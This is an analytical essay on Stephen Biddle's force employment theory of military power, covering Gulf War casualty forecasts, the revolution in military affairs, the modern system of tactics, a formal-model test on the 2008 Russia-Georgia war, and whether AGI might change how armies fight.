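# Force employment, technology and the military significance of AGI

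## Technology, numbers and the use of forces as explanations of victory

Soldiers and scholars have long disagreed about what decides battles between armies. Some point to numbers, some to better weapons, and some to force employment, the doctrine and tactics by which an army uses its troops and weapons. Stephen Biddle, an American political scientist, has given one of the fullest modern defences of the force employment explanation, and in the 1990s and 2000s he used it to argue that new technology was not about to transform land warfare. Governments now hear a similar claim about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Whether Biddle's reasoning also applies to AGI depends on how his theory works and which wars it covers.

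### Casualty forecasts before the 1991 Gulf War

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, a US-led coalition prepared to drive it out. Congress had to vote on the use of force, and much of the debate was about how many Americans would die. In early September *U.S. News & World Report* published an estimate of 20,000 to 30,000 dead and wounded, which it attributed to the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the National Security Council. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016) reports other official figures that were as high or higher. The Army's personnel command expected about 40,000 losses, and in December medical staff reportedly told the Defense Secretary to expect 20,000 casualties, including 7,000 deaths. The early estimates probably assumed a frontal attack by a single Army corps and a Marine force. The administration then approved a flanking offensive with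 two corps, but in mid-February the personnel command still forecast 20,000 casualties in the first five days.

Analysts outside government made their own forecasts. Trevor Dupuy, a retired colonel who built combat models from historical data, presented his forecast to the House Armed Services Committee on 13 December 1990, according to The Dupuy Institute's *Forecasting the 1990-1991 Gulf War* (2016). The table combines the institute's figures with those that The Seattle Times' *Prophets And Losses* (1991) collected just after the fighting.

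| Forecaster | Basis | Forecast for US forces |
|---|---|---|
| Barry Posen, political scientist | Casualty rates from Normandy in 1944 and Israel's wars of 1967 and 1973 | 4,000 to 10,000 casualties, with 1,000 dead at the low end; about 20 days of ground fighting |
| Joshua Epstein, Brookings Institution | A computer model of combat, the Adaptive Dynamic Model | 3,344 to 16,059 casualties, of whom 1,049 to 4,136 killed; 15 to 21 days |
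| Trevor Dupuy | A combat model built on historical data | At least 1,300 killed; up to 15,000 casualties |
| John Mearsheimer, political scientist | A qualitative comparison of the two armies | Fewer than 1,000 killed; a week or less |

About 150 Americans died in action. In a *Transformation* review of Biddle's work, Owens (2006) writes that the closest pre-war estimate was off by a factor of two and most were off by more than a factor of ten.

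Some of the forecasters defended themselves afterwards. Epstein told The Seattle Times that his model was a model of war and did not apply because the Iraqis had not resisted. That reading is open to dispute, but even on his account, how the Iraqi army would fight decided the casualty figure, and his assumption about that was wrong. Edward Luttwak, a defence consultant who had told the Senate that thousands would die, said he had been arguing for air power over a ground attack and had never offered his real forecast. So a few of the errors were advocacy and are not evidence about forecasting methods.

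The analysts also got some things right. Brookings' *Estimating Casualties in a War to Overthrow Saddam* notes that the outside scholars generally came closer than the Pentagon, and that virtually all of them correctly expected a short, decisive war with far fewer American losses than Vietnam or Korea, though they misjudged the number of casualties. The episode doesn't settle whether numbers or judgement make better forecasts. The Dupuy Institute credits Mearsheimer's qualitative estimate as the most accurate. *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm*, a study by Anderson, a US Army major, draws nearly the opposite lesson, finding that Army planners working from the doctrine of the day overestimated badly and that Dupuy's historical statistics did far better. Dupuy's minimum was still some nine times too high. Mearsheimer correctly judged the difference in quality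 between the two armies, which a count of tanks does not capture.

### Preponderance, technology and force employment

Biddle's *Military Power* (2004) starts from failed predictions about war. Europeans in 1914 expected a short war of movement, and Allied leaders in 1940 expected something like the trenches. After the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, many commentators declared the tank obsolete, but less than twenty years later American tanks crossed the Iraqi desert with very few losses. Biddle sorts existing explanations of victory into three groups, which The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) describes with examples.

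Preponderance is superiority in numbers of troops and weapons, or in the economic resources behind them. The usual example is Germany's defeat in both world wars. Owens reports a consensus among military historians that the German army fought better than its opponents at the level of battles and campaigns, but lost because of Allied material superiority and bad German strategy. More refined versions of the explanation use troops per kilometre of front, or thresholds such as the 3-1 rule, by which an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to succeed.

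Technological explanations of victory come in two forms. One appeals to systemic technology, the general state of weapons technology available to all sides in a period. On this view, the machine gun favoured defenders everywhere in the late nineteenth century, and the tank later gave the advantage back to attackers. The other appeals to dyadic technology, the technological advantage that one combatant has over its opponent, as when one army's tanks can detect and hit targets from further away than the enemy's.

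The dyadic view has a mathematical form in the equations of Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer who published them during the First World War. Suppose Blue has B shooters and Red has R, that each Blue shooter destroys enemies at a rate b, and that each Red shooter does so at a rate r. Each side then loses shooters in proportion to the fire coming at it:

dB/dt = −rR and dR/dt = −bB

The two sides are evenly matched when bB² = rR². Numbers are squared and weapon quality is not, so 1,000 Blue shooters need weapons four times as effective to match 2,000 Red ones. The equation can reflect how the two armies fight only through the rates b and r, which change enormously if Red's infantry lies behind a wall and Blue's stands in a field, even with the same weapons. According to The Dupuy Institute, combat modellers tend to hold force employment constant or leave it out because they believe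 that nobody can measure its effects. In 1991 Paul Davis and Donald Blumenthal, analysts at the RAND Corporation, coined the lasting name "the base of sand problem" for the wider weakness of such models.

Military staffs and historians usually explain victory by force employment, the remaining family of explanations. Biddle's example is the North Vietnamese army between 1965 and 1972, which was so poorly equipped but well handled that anyone judging it by its weapons would underrate it. Writers in this tradition often include morale, leadership and experience, but Biddle considers only doctrine and tactics, partly so that he can describe them precisely enough to test.

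In *Military Power*, Stephen Biddle criticizes all three explanations. Nobody has found empirical support for the 3-1 rule or Lanchester's equations, and he finds that standard measures of national capability predict the winners of past wars about as well as a coin toss. He grants that predictions from force employment also have a poor record, but objects that earlier writers relied on intuition, which the book tries to replace with a theory. In that theory, armies survive modern firepower through a set of methods, developed by 1918, that he calls the modern system. These methods, which include cover, dispersion and suppressive fire, reduce exposure, the degree to which the enemy can see and hit troops and vehicles.

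### What Biddle means by military capability

Armed forces defend borders, invade, hunt terrorists, keep the peace and enforce sanctions, and an army good at one of these jobs may be bad at another. Governments also have different priorities for the same job. One may bomb for months to spare its infantry, while another invades at once and accepts more deaths to shorten the war. Biddle concludes that no single measure of capability can serve for every conflict, so he limits his explanation to one mission.

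He uses "military capability" to mean the ability to take or hold territory, judged by ground gained, casualties and time. An attacker is more capable if it can destroy a larger defending force over a larger area, with fewer losses of its own and in less time. A defender is more capable if it can limit its own losses and the ground it gives up, inflict more casualties and hold out longer. The theory covers mid- to high-intensity land war, in which organised armies fight over ground, but not nuclear deterrence, fighting at sea, coercion by bombing alone, or peacekeeping.

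Capability in this sense does not decide who wins a war. A weak state can outlast a strong one if it cares more about the outcome. Owens's most important criticism of the book is that Germany lost both world wars even though its army was better handled. This criticism applies less to Biddle, who studies campaigns and operations, than to anyone who uses his theory to predict who will win wars. Still, a defence ministry that wants to know whether it would win a long industrial war needs more than a theory of how armies gain and lose ground.

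### The revolution in military affairs

Many observers instead saw 1991 as evidence of a revolution in military affairs (RMA), in which new technology abruptly changes the nature of military power and armed forces must rebuild themselves around it. *Colin Gray, the RMA, and the Rise of Drone Warfare* (Wirtz, 2025) traces the idea from Soviet theorists of the 1970s to Washington, where it flourished two decades later. Precision weapons had disabled Iraqi command posts, and satellite navigation had let American armoured divisions cross an empty desert and surprise Iraq's best troops. By 1996 Vice Admiral William Owens (not the reviewer of Biddle's book) was proposing a "system of systems". Sensors would find a target, a network would pass its position to whoever could best reach it, and a precision weapon would destroy it from a distance. If that worked reliably, long-range strikes would do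 most of the killing, ground troops would shrink to a force of scouts, and the contest for information would replace the battle to break through a front.

In the better versions of the thesis, as Wirtz describes it, a revolution required new organisations and new doctrine as well as new weapons. Both sides of the argument therefore agreed that methods matter, but they disagreed over whether the new technology made the old methods obsolete. The advocates held that it did. In one definition that Wirtz quotes, such revolutions "render obsolete or subordinate existing means of conducting war".

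Later wars seemed to support the idea of a revolution in military affairs (RMA). *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts*, a paper from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, says that the air campaigns in Bosnia and Kosovo strengthened the belief that the United States could achieve its aims largely from the air, although substantial local ground forces were fighting in both places. The RMA also appealed because budgets were falling after the Cold War, and it seemed to offer a way to do more with a smaller force.

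The Pentagon turned the thesis into policy under the names "transformation" and network-centric warfare, the idea that dispersed units sharing one picture of the battlefield can act faster than an enemy without one. Its 2003 planning guidance, which Owens quotes, called for forces that were "less platform-centric and more network-centric", with units coordinating themselves. The US Army's Future Combat Systems programme applied the idea to vehicles. It would replace heavy tanks with a family of lighter vehicles and robots on a common network, and crews would accept thinner armour because they would know where the enemy was before the enemy could shoot. Defense Secretary Robert Gates ended the programme in 2009, after the Army had spent many billions of dollars on it, arguing that its premise did not fit the close-quarters fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan. Work on networks continued, and Wirtz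 judges that the United States built much of the promised system for finding and striking targets, but that as the system matured it came to seem somewhat less capable of winning wars on its own.

### Different reasons for doubt

*Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle 1996) argues that the Coalition won the 1991 Gulf War through a combination of its technology and Iraqi weakness, and that neither explains the victory alone. The Coalition's advanced weapons made the consequences of Iraqi mistakes unusually severe, but the same weapons would achieve much less against an army that made fewer mistakes. Biddle therefore warned the Pentagon that rebuilding its forces around long-range strike could leave them weaker against a skilled opponent.

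Colin Gray, a British-American strategist also writing in 1996, conceded more. By Wirtz's account, he accepted that information technology might change how states fight and might sometimes decide a war. But he doubted that the advantage would last, because opponents study what beat them and copy what they can, especially quickly when the technology comes from commercial firms. An army that depends on data also becomes vulnerable to losing it. Gray thought the debate was too narrow as well. War is a political activity, and many observers in 1996 expected future wars to be small and irregular, with precision strike playing only a supporting role. The attacks of September 2001 and the campaigns that followed fit that expectation better than they fit the RMA.

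In a 2003 study, H. R. McMaster, a US Army officer who had commanded a cavalry troop in the Gulf War, argued that commanders would never have the near-complete knowledge that network-centric warfare assumed and transformation plans relied on. The enemy hides, deceives and changes its behaviour, and much of what a commander needs to know concerns intentions. A sensor that could find every hidden soldier would seriously weaken Biddle's theory, which depends on troops being able to hide. It would leave McMaster's argument largely intact, because knowing where everyone is does not tell a commander what they will do next.

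Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, studied how military units use computers. He concluded that information technology grows more complex and more essential without giving anyone a lasting decisive advantage, according to passages quoted in a review of his book *Information Technology and Military Power* in the *Texas National Security Review*. Biddle, by contrast, expects a widening gap between armies that can master difficult methods and armies that cannot.

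### The question about AGI

Wirtz lists artificial intelligence among the technologies that now seem about to bring the next sharp change in how wars are fought, and AGI is its most ambitious form. Some definitions of AGI require the performance of a typical professional and others that of the best experts, and only some include physical work. Cognitive work matters most for military purposes, because it includes planning an attack, coordinating artillery with infantry and deciding when to commit a reserve.

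The simplest sceptical argument is that similar predictions have failed before. Owens lists predictions that dynamite, the machine gun, the naval torpedo, the bomber and the nuclear bomb would revolutionise war, and calls them commonplace and wrong. The nuclear bomb is a doubtful example, since it arguably did revolutionise war. A list of failed predictions also doesn't give a failure rate, because it omits the ones that came true, and Owens notes that some armed forces have changed too slowly. Past failures are a reason to ask for evidence before rebuilding an army, but they don't show that the next prediction is false.

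Biddle's theory explains why earlier technologies disappointed by arguing that what a weapon achieves depends on how both sides use their forces. In every case he studied, people directed that use. Officers wrote the doctrine, sergeants led squads from cover to cover, and staffs worked out where the reserves should go. A machine that could do much of this work would differ from a better tank or sensor because it might change how forces are used, the variable that Biddle credits with deciding battles. Skeptics of military revolutions have a good record, but it comes from technologies that left the thinking to soldiers, so it may not justify doubting a revolution brought about by AGI.

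## How the modern system protects armies from new weapons

Biddle's explanation starts with the firepower that every European army faced in 1914. Magazine rifles, machine guns and quick-firing artillery had multiplied the fire that a few defenders could put on open ground, and industrial economies could keep those weapons supplied for years. A soldier walking steadily needs about five minutes to cross 400 metres, long enough for one machine gun firing 450 rounds a minute to fire more than 2,000 bullets. The Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War had given some warning of this, but armies still attacked in dense formations. Biddle judges that such exposed mass movement had become suicidal by 1914.

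Trenches protected soldiers on the Western Front but did not help them take ground, so between 1914 and 1918 the armies there looked for a way to move under fire. Largely by trial and error, they arrived at much the same methods. In *Military Power*, Biddle credits these methods, rather than the tank, with ending the trench stalemate. The tactical methods concern how companies and platoons fight, and the operational ones concern how commanders spread divisions along a front and move them during a campaign.

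### How an attack works

Suppose a company of 150 soldiers has to take a low ridge 600 metres away, held by a platoon with two machine guns. Between them lie a ditch, some hedges and a ruined farm. If the company walks forward in a line, both guns can fire at it the whole way, and any shell that lands among the soldiers will hit several of them.

A company using the modern system looks for cover and concealment. Cover, such as the bank of a ditch, stops bullets. Concealment, such as a hedge, only stops the defenders from seeing the soldiers, so it fails if the defenders guess where to fire. The company also disperses into groups of eight or ten, spaced well apart, so that one shell can hit fewer people. These groups can use small folds in the ground that could never hide 150 people together.

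The hiding places don't join up all the way to the ridge, so the groups still have to cross gaps. They rely on suppressive fire, which need not kill anyone. It is meant to keep the defenders' heads down, because a gunner crouching at the bottom of a trench can't aim. The effect ends soon after the firing does, so one group shoots while its neighbour runs twenty metres to the next bank, and then they swap.

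The captain can't direct all this from the rear, because he can't see what each group sees, and a route that is safe for one group may be deadly for the group beside it. So sergeants and lieutenants choose their own routes and decide when to move. Biddle calls this small-unit independent manoeuvre. It also lets them exploit opportunities nobody planned for. If one group reaches the farm, it can fire along the length of the defenders' trench, and the machine gunners must either turn their guns to face it or let it shoot.

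The company also needs help from other kinds of troops. Combined arms means the coordinated use of infantry, armour, artillery, engineers and aircraft so that each makes up for the others' weaknesses. Artillery can suppress a ridge from many kilometres away, but it has to stop or shift its fire before its own infantry arrive. Mortars and machine guns that travel with the infantry then keep up the fire while they cross the last stretch. Tanks can cross ground swept by machine guns, but their crews see poorly, and a hidden soldier with an anti-tank weapon can destroy one at close range unless infantry find that soldier first. Engineers clear the wire and mines that would otherwise hold everyone up in the open.

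Each of these methods creates a difficulty that another has to solve. Dispersion protects soldiers from shells but takes them out of their captain's sight, so it works only if junior leaders can act alone. Once they act alone, their movements are harder to match to the artillery's timetable. An army that copies half of the methods may therefore get much less than half of the protection. Even when everything works, attackers who move from cover to cover advance far more slowly than soldiers on a road.

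### How a defence works

To defeat an army, an offensive has to get through a whole defended zone before the enemy can bring up troops to block it. Suppose two armies of 20 divisions face each other along 200 km of front, and the defender spreads its divisions evenly, one to every 10 km. The attacker can leave ten divisions to watch 180 km and mass the other ten on the remaining 20 km, where they meet only two. The attacker then has a five-to-one advantage in that sector, even though the armies are the same size. Biddle calls this differential concentration. It works because the attacker picks the place and time, while the defender has to guard everywhere. The attacker also takes a risk, since the defender might strike a sector the attacker has thinned out.

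In a passage reprinted in the Dupuy Institute's *Dupuy’s Verities* (2019), Trevor Dupuy wrote that successful defence "requires depth and reserves", and that a defence strung out in a single line is disastrously vulnerable. His classic example was Napoleon's crossing of the Po in 1796. He called specious the argument that an outnumbered defender can't spare troops to wait behind the front. Dupuy drew his conclusion from the history of war in general, including wars long before the machine gun, so depth and reserves are older than the rest of the modern system. The change by 1918 was that armies combined them with concealment and dispersion.

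In the example, the defender could instead keep eight divisions in reserve and spread the other twelve through a zone 15 km deep. Only about one division would then be in the path of the attack, so the attackers would take some ground. But they would have to fight through one hidden position after another without knowing which were strongly held. Their artillery would have to stop firing to move up, and their units would lose touch with each other. If they needed four days to cross the zone, six of the reserve divisions might have arrived. Leaving losses aside, ten attacking divisions would then face about seven, and the attackers' advantage would have fallen from 5:1 to less than 3:2.

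Depth gives the defender time to bring up reserves, which would otherwise probably arrive after the attackers had passed through. Without reserves, a deep defence only delays the attacker. Reserves also allow a counterattack, in which fresh troops hit tired soldiers who have advanced beyond their artillery support and are holding unfamiliar ground.

Biddle describes two kinds of offensive. In the first, the attacker tries to break through and then drive into the enemy's rear, overrunning headquarters, supply dumps and artillery. Success is the most valuable outcome in land war because it can combine large gains, short duration and low casualties, but it is rare against a deep defence with reserves. The second kind, an attack with limited aims, is safer but gains less. The attacker seizes a few kilometres and stops to consolidate before overextending itself.

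### What the theory predicts about new weapons

Exposure matters more as weapons improve, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a weapon kills 10% of exposed soldiers in an hour and its successor kills 40%. An army with 80% of its soldiers exposed loses 8% of its strength an hour to the old weapon and 32% to the new one. An army with 5% exposed loses 0.5% to the old weapon and 2% to the new one. The first army can't survive more than a few hours against the new weapon, while the second can go on fighting.

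But losses have quadrupled for both armies, so this calculation alone doesn't establish Biddle's stronger claim that better weapons make little difference when both armies use the modern system. That claim also requires the armies to adapt. Biddle holds that the principles have stayed the same since 1918, but that troops must now apply them better by hiding better, spreading out further and coordinating more tightly. In the example, the careful army would have to cut its exposure from 5% to 1.25% to bring its losses back to 0.5%. Biddle's forecast that old methods will survive new weapons depends on how far armies can keep adapting in this way, which is an empirical question.

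The table sets out what the theory leads one to expect from each pairing of attacker and defender.

| Attacker uses the modern system? | Defender uses it? | Expected result | Effect of better weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Limited gains at a slow pace; breakthrough is rare | Small |
| Yes | No | The defence breaks, even if the attacker has fewer troops or older equipment | Large, at the defender's expense |
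| No | Yes | The attack fails with heavy losses, even if the attacker has more troops or newer equipment | Large, at the attacker's expense |
| No | No | Numbers and technology count for most | Large, and hard to predict |

Biddle expects the average result to change little and results to vary more as the gap between armies grows. If systemic technology decided battles, as one older explanation holds, attackers everywhere would do better in some decades and defenders in others. Biddle also expects very one-sided victories mainly over exposed enemies, whereas the better-equipped side would do well against any opponent if dyadic technology were decisive, as the other older explanation holds.

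Numerical preponderance should likewise matter most to armies that can keep their troops alive long enough to use them, because an extra division adds little if enemy fire destroys it on the way to the battle. In the theory, long-range strikes slow everyone down and inflict losses on troops who move in the open. But they don't reliably destroy well-hidden troops, so attackers still have to clear those troops out at close range.

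Defence ministries often judge a weapon by simulating its use. Biddle points out that the same weapon can look excellent in a study that assumes an exposed enemy and terrible in one that assumes a careful enemy. If nobody chose that assumption deliberately, the result may reveal little about the weapon's value.

The theory's main prediction would be wrong if exposed armies repeatedly beat careful ones through numbers or technology alone. If long-range strikes repeatedly succeeded against hidden and dispersed troops without any close fighting, that would undermine the idea that exposure determines how much a weapon achieves. Biddle looked for such results in his historical and statistical tests.

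### Why many armies cannot adopt it

Any government can read the manuals that describe the modern system, and the basic ideas are a century old. If the methods are as effective as Biddle claims, he has to explain why so many threatened states have not adopted them. In *Military Power* he lists several obstacles, most of them political or social.

Skill is the most obvious obstacle to adopting the modern system. A conscript can learn to shoot and dig in a few months. A squad leader has to read the ground, judge when enemy fire has slackened, call for artillery and keep eight frightened people moving, and learning this takes years and realistic exercises. Armies that rely on short-service conscripts discharge them at about the time they become useful. Training also competes for money with equipment, which bureaucracies and arms manufacturers often prefer. Biddle warns against paying for modernisation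 by cutting training and readiness.

Delegation is harder still for some governments. The modern system needs junior officers and sergeants who make decisions without asking permission. A ruler who came to power in a coup, or who fears one, has good reason not to want such people commanding troops. He may prefer officers who wait for orders and units that can't easily cooperate. These precautions help protect him from a coup but make his army more vulnerable to a foreign enemy. Divisions of class, ethnicity or culture can have a similar effect, because officers who distrust their soldiers will not let them out of sight.

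Defence in depth requires a government to let the enemy advance into its territory. A large country can give up 15 km of farmland for a week, but a small one, or one with its main cities near the border, may lose what it was fighting to protect. In any country, the people who live in the forward zone vote or have relatives in the army, which makes their land harder to give up. Reserves that can counterattack can usually also attack, so neighbours, and voters at home who oppose war, may regard them as a threat.

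These obstacles make it plausible that armies with similar weapons differ greatly in what they can do, but Biddle doesn't fully explain which states will overcome them and when. Regime type is not a reliable guide, since some autocracies have built excellent armies and some democracies have fielded poor ones. An analyst who wants to forecast a war therefore has to judge each army's force employment separately. Analysts also risk concluding after a battle that the loser must have lacked the modern system. The theory is only testable if someone can describe an army's methods without knowing the result. This is often possible, since observers can check whether tanks were dug in, how deep the defence was and how many troops the commander held back.

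### The formal model

The appendix to *Military Power* turns the argument into a mathematical model, so Biddle has to state how much skill produces how much success. The model derives his three measures of capability (casualties, ground gained and duration) from the size of the two armies, their technology and how each uses its forces.

The attacker chooses how wide a sector to assault and how fast to advance. Biddle defines assault velocity in an unusual way:

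assault velocity = distance from the starting point to the objective ÷ time from the first preparatory action to the planned arrival of the first troops

The time used to calculate assault velocity includes preparation. If an attack on an objective 10 km away takes one day after five days of bombardment, its velocity is about 1.7 km a day. Without the bombardment, it would be 10 km a day. Assault velocity therefore measures haste as much as speed on the ground. A fast attack has probably skipped some of the reconnaissance, suppression and covered movement that a slower one has time for.

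The attacker achieves a breakthrough if it gains more ground than the defence is deep:

ground gained > depth of the defence

Outside the book, analysts have seldom applied the model to actual wars. *Blitzkrieg reconsidered* (Eisler, 2015) applies it to the 2008 Russia-Georgia war, keeping Biddle's equations and almost all of his fixed values. The table lists the main variables and the direction in which each one moves the result, based partly on Eisler's application.

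| Variable | What it measures | Effect of a higher value on the chance of a breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Assault velocity | Pace of the attack, including preparation | Lowers it, once the pace exceeds the one that gains most ground |
| Exposed fraction | Share of the defender's forward troops that the attacker can readily hit | Raises it |
| Reserve velocity | Distance the defender's reserves travel in a day | Raises it, in Eisler's application |
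| Assault frontage | Width of the sector under attack | Spreads a given force more thinly, so tends to lower it |
| Depth | Distance from the front to the rear of the defence | Lowers it |
| Theatre width | Length of front that the defender has to guard | Raises it, because the defender is thinner everywhere |
| Attacker's relative numbers | Ratio of attacking to defending troops | Raises it |
| Attacker's relative technology | How recent its tanks and aircraft are, compared with the defender's | Raises it, mainly against exposed troops |

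According to *Blitzkrieg reconsidered*, slower reserves make a breakthrough harder in the formal model. This is surprising because, in the verbal theory, reserves save the defence by arriving in time, so faster reserves should make a breakthrough harder. A plausible reason is that reserves moving fast along roads are exposed to air and artillery attack, while reserves moving slowly under cover arrive later but in better condition. The relationship can't hold at the extreme, because reserves that never arrive are no help, so it presumably reverses at some point.

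How much depth a defender needs depends on how the attacker plans to attack, and the attacker's best speed depends on the defence. Biddle therefore treats the campaign as a game and looks for a saddle point, a pair of choices that neither side can improve on by changing only its own. A commander who departs from it gives a competent enemy an opening. The model can show both what each side ought to do and what happens if one of them does something else. Real commanders may not find the best choice, and politics may forbid it, so Biddle's predictions need information about how each army actually fights.

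### Applying the model to Russia and Georgia in 2008

Russia and Georgia fought for five days in August 2008 over South Ossetia, a region that had broken away from Georgia. Russian troops entered it from the north through the Roki Tunnel. Russia had more troops, but Georgia had slightly better technology by the model's measure. This measure is based on the average date at which each side's main armoured vehicles and aircraft first appeared, weighted by how many of each took part. Georgia scored 9.59 and Russia 8.18. Georgia had, for example, fitted its ground-attack jets with modern navigation equipment.

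Eisler had to estimate the remaining inputs from the events of the war. He put the width of the theatre at 250 km, following the border from the tunnel to the Black Sea port of Ochamchira. He based reserve velocity on a Georgian brigade at Senaki, which received orders at midnight and was ready to fight about 150 km away 18 hours later, a rate of 200 km a day. He assumed the Russians could readily hit 50% of Georgia's forward troops, the figure Biddle uses for a defence without the modern system.

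Assault velocity was harder to determine. On 8 August the Russians covered about 60 km from the tunnel to the northern edge of Tskhinvali, the regional capital, but that could be called a road march rather than an assault. Eisler therefore also considered the attack of 11 August, which covered about 20 km from Tskhinvali to the town of Variani. Both advances were far faster than the model's maximum speed for a breakthrough.

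With these inputs, the model predicts that Georgia would contain the attack. With everything else unchanged, it predicts a Russian breakthrough only if Georgian exposure reaches 95%. The prediction is less stable if the Russians advance at the slower pace that would gain them the most ground. Georgia then contains them if its exposure is just 10% lower, or if its reserves move at 80 km a day instead of 200.

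Georgia did not contain the attack. The Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy reports that Russian forces had reached the Mtskheta area, just outside the Georgian capital, by the fourth day. The institute describes the ground there as rich in natural defensive positions, with forest for cover and concealment. So a lack of places to hide doesn't explain the collapse, at least on the approach to the capital.

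Exceptional Russian skill is also an unlikely explanation. *Blitzkrieg reconsidered* recounts that on the evening of 8 August, troops on the Russian side fired missiles at one of their own aircraft because nobody had told them that Russian planes had joined the fighting. Unofficial counts attribute only 48 of 67 Russian deaths to enemy fire. Both details suggest that the Russian army coordinated its arms badly, yet it advanced quickly.

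Eisler attributes the result to morale and cohesion. He argues that psychological shock can limit how well soldiers perform even when they follow modern-system doctrine, and that a theory with only technical and tactical variables will miss this effect. This is a serious objection to Biddle's decision to leave morale out. The model can represent a defender with half its troops exposed, but it has no variable for troops who leave well-hidden positions because they believe the battle is lost. The omission may matter more for the modern system than for older ways of fighting, because dispersed soldiers are out of their officers' sight and have to keep fighting largely of their own accord.

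Another possible reading is that Georgian exposure was higher than the 50% Eisler assumes. Eisler defends that figure by noting that a lower one would strengthen the model's prediction that Georgia would hold, but a higher one could make the model fit the outcome. The Georgians had no prepared defences when they met the Russians, and troops caught on the move may be far more exposed than a garrison in position. It is less clear that 95% is believable, since it would mean that almost nobody found cover.

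The speed estimates are also somewhat uncertain. Biddle's definition measures time from the first preparatory action, and Eisler counted a single day. Georgia released an intercepted phone call from the early hours of 7 August in which a border guard reported that armour had come through the tunnel, so Russian preparations may have begun earlier. A longer count would lower the assault velocity, though perhaps not enough to change the prediction.

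Eisler also notes that the model has most difficulty with two armies that both lack the modern system, especially when neither has an overwhelming advantage in numbers or technology. The 2008 war was such a case, with Russia ahead in numbers and Georgia ahead in equipment. One wrong prediction under those conditions doesn't refute the theory. A rout of well-trained troops in prepared positions would have been much stronger evidence against it. But the error does show that the formal model can fail even with inputs that seem reasonable, so a forecaster who relies on it should ask separately whether the troops will stand and fight.

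### The condition under which the system would fail

The modern system depends on the ability to hide, and Biddle accepts that technology could take that ability away. In *Military Power* he writes that the system would lose its value if sensors and weapons could reliably find and destroy any target, whatever the terrain and however well hidden. Cover, concealment and dispersion would be largely pointless on such a transparent battlefield, and the side with better sensors and more missiles might then win. Writing in 2004, Biddle saw no such development on the way.

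This condition is hard to meet because a sensor has to pick out soldiers under trees, in cellars and beneath camouflage nets, and tell them apart from civilians and decoys. A weapon then has to reach them before they move, and if they are in a bunker, it will stop most shells even when the attacker knows where it is. The attacker also needs enough sensors and weapons to do this to a whole army while that army tries to jam, deceive or destroy them. A technology that does only part of this makes the battlefield more dangerous, but on Biddle's account skilled troops respond with better camouflage, fewer radio signals and wider spacing.

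That response can also weaken an army, which Biddle's emphasis on survival can obscure. Troops who hide better usually move more slowly and gather in smaller groups. At some point they may be safe from most enemy weapons but unable to mass for an attack or shift reserves in time. Biddle defines capability by ground gained and time as well as casualties, so such an army has lost much of its capability even though no sensor can find every soldier. New surveillance could therefore change land warfare a great deal without fully meeting his condition, and the drone war in Ukraine has made this possibility much less hypothetical.

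## Why the Coalition lost so few soldiers in the 1991 Gulf War

Advocates of a revolution in military affairs found their best evidence in the 1991 Gulf War, in which Coalition aircraft struck Iraqi forces for six weeks before a four-day ground campaign. Biddle instead attributes the Coalition's low losses to the combination of its technology and Iraqi mistakes, and he bases this explanation mainly on the details of the ground campaign.

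### The result to explain

About 795,000 Coalition troops defeated an Iraqi army of several hundred thousand and lost 240 dead, fewer than one in 3,000. By Biddle's figures, Israel's loss rate was more than ten times as high in the Six-Day War of 1967, and Germany's was more than twenty times as high in Poland in 1939 and France in 1940. The US Marines who took the Pacific island of Tarawa in 1943 died at about a thousand times the Coalition's rate.

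These rates divide deaths by everyone in the theatre, including many people who worked far behind the front, so a small island assault like Tarawa is a poor comparison. Tank losses offer a rough check. In 1967 Arab armies with about 2,250 tanks destroyed some 300 Israeli tanks, or one for every 7.5 Arab tanks. In 1991 at least 600 Iraqi tanks fought back on the ground and the Coalition lost 15 tanks, or one for every 40 Iraqi tanks that fought. The Iraqis therefore did about five times worse than the Arab armies of 1967, or about eighteen times worse if all 2,000 Iraqi tanks that survived the bombing fought. Biddle calls the comparison crude, since other weapons also destroy tanks.

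Existing theories can explain why the Coalition won, but surprisingly few of its soldiers died, even compared with the winning side's deaths in earlier routs.

### Explanations that rely on one cause

Much of the heaviest fighting came between 26 and 28 February. The Coalition's VII Corps had swung around the Iraqi border defences through the desert to the west. It then turned east to attack the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, who were trying to hold open a line of retreat. VII Corps destroyed as many as 1,350 tanks. It lost no more than 36 armoured vehicles to enemy fire, and 47 of its soldiers died.

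Air power does not seem to fully explain the Coalition's low losses, although it is the usual explanation. Bombing before the ground war destroyed about 48% of the Iraqi tanks in the theatre and just under 60% of the artillery, but some 2,000 tanks and 2,100 other armoured vehicles survived, and the Republican Guard lost less than 24% of its tanks. Nor did the bombing break the morale of every Iraqi unit. Biddle counts at least 600 tanks and 600 other armoured vehicles in divisions that resisted VII Corps. The entire German army in Normandy had fewer than 500 tanks in July 1944.

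The conscripts at the border had lost whatever morale they had, and they surrendered in large numbers. The Guard resisted. American crews heard bullets fired from a few hundred metres away hitting their vehicles, and some Iraqi infantry hid until the Americans had driven past, then fired rockets at them from behind. At least one battalion stayed and fought even though it had time to escape or surrender.

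Others credited the American M1A1 tank. Its thermal sight detected heat, so it worked at night and through dust, and its gun could destroy an Iraqi tank from 3 km. Rochlin and Demchak describe the enthusiasm for high-tech systems after the war, and critics' reply that the fighting had come to resemble a structured training exercise. Biddle offers the US Marines as a counterexample. Most of their tanks were M60A1s, a 1960s design without thermal sights, yet they lost fewer tanks than the Army, both in total and proportionally. The comparison is imperfect because the Marine Corps estimated that most of the Iraqi armoured vehicles it destroyed were empty.

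Biddle also cites the Army's National Training Center in the Mojave Desert, where units with M1A1 tanks usually lose mock battles to a resident force that imitates the Republican Guard's Soviet-designed T-72s. The resident force practises constantly on ground it knows. Its wins are good evidence that skill can offset better tanks, but weak evidence of how many soldiers would die in a real battle.

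Just after the war, Grant (1991) argued in the *Los Angeles Times* that skilful strategy also deserved credit, even in an age of advanced weapons. Many later accounts stress the "left hook", VII Corps' sweep around the border defences. The sweep spared the corps most of the Iraqi obstacles, but its main battles with the Republican Guard were frontal attacks on prepared positions, from the direction the Iraqis expected. The Marines attacked straight through the border defences and also lost few troops.

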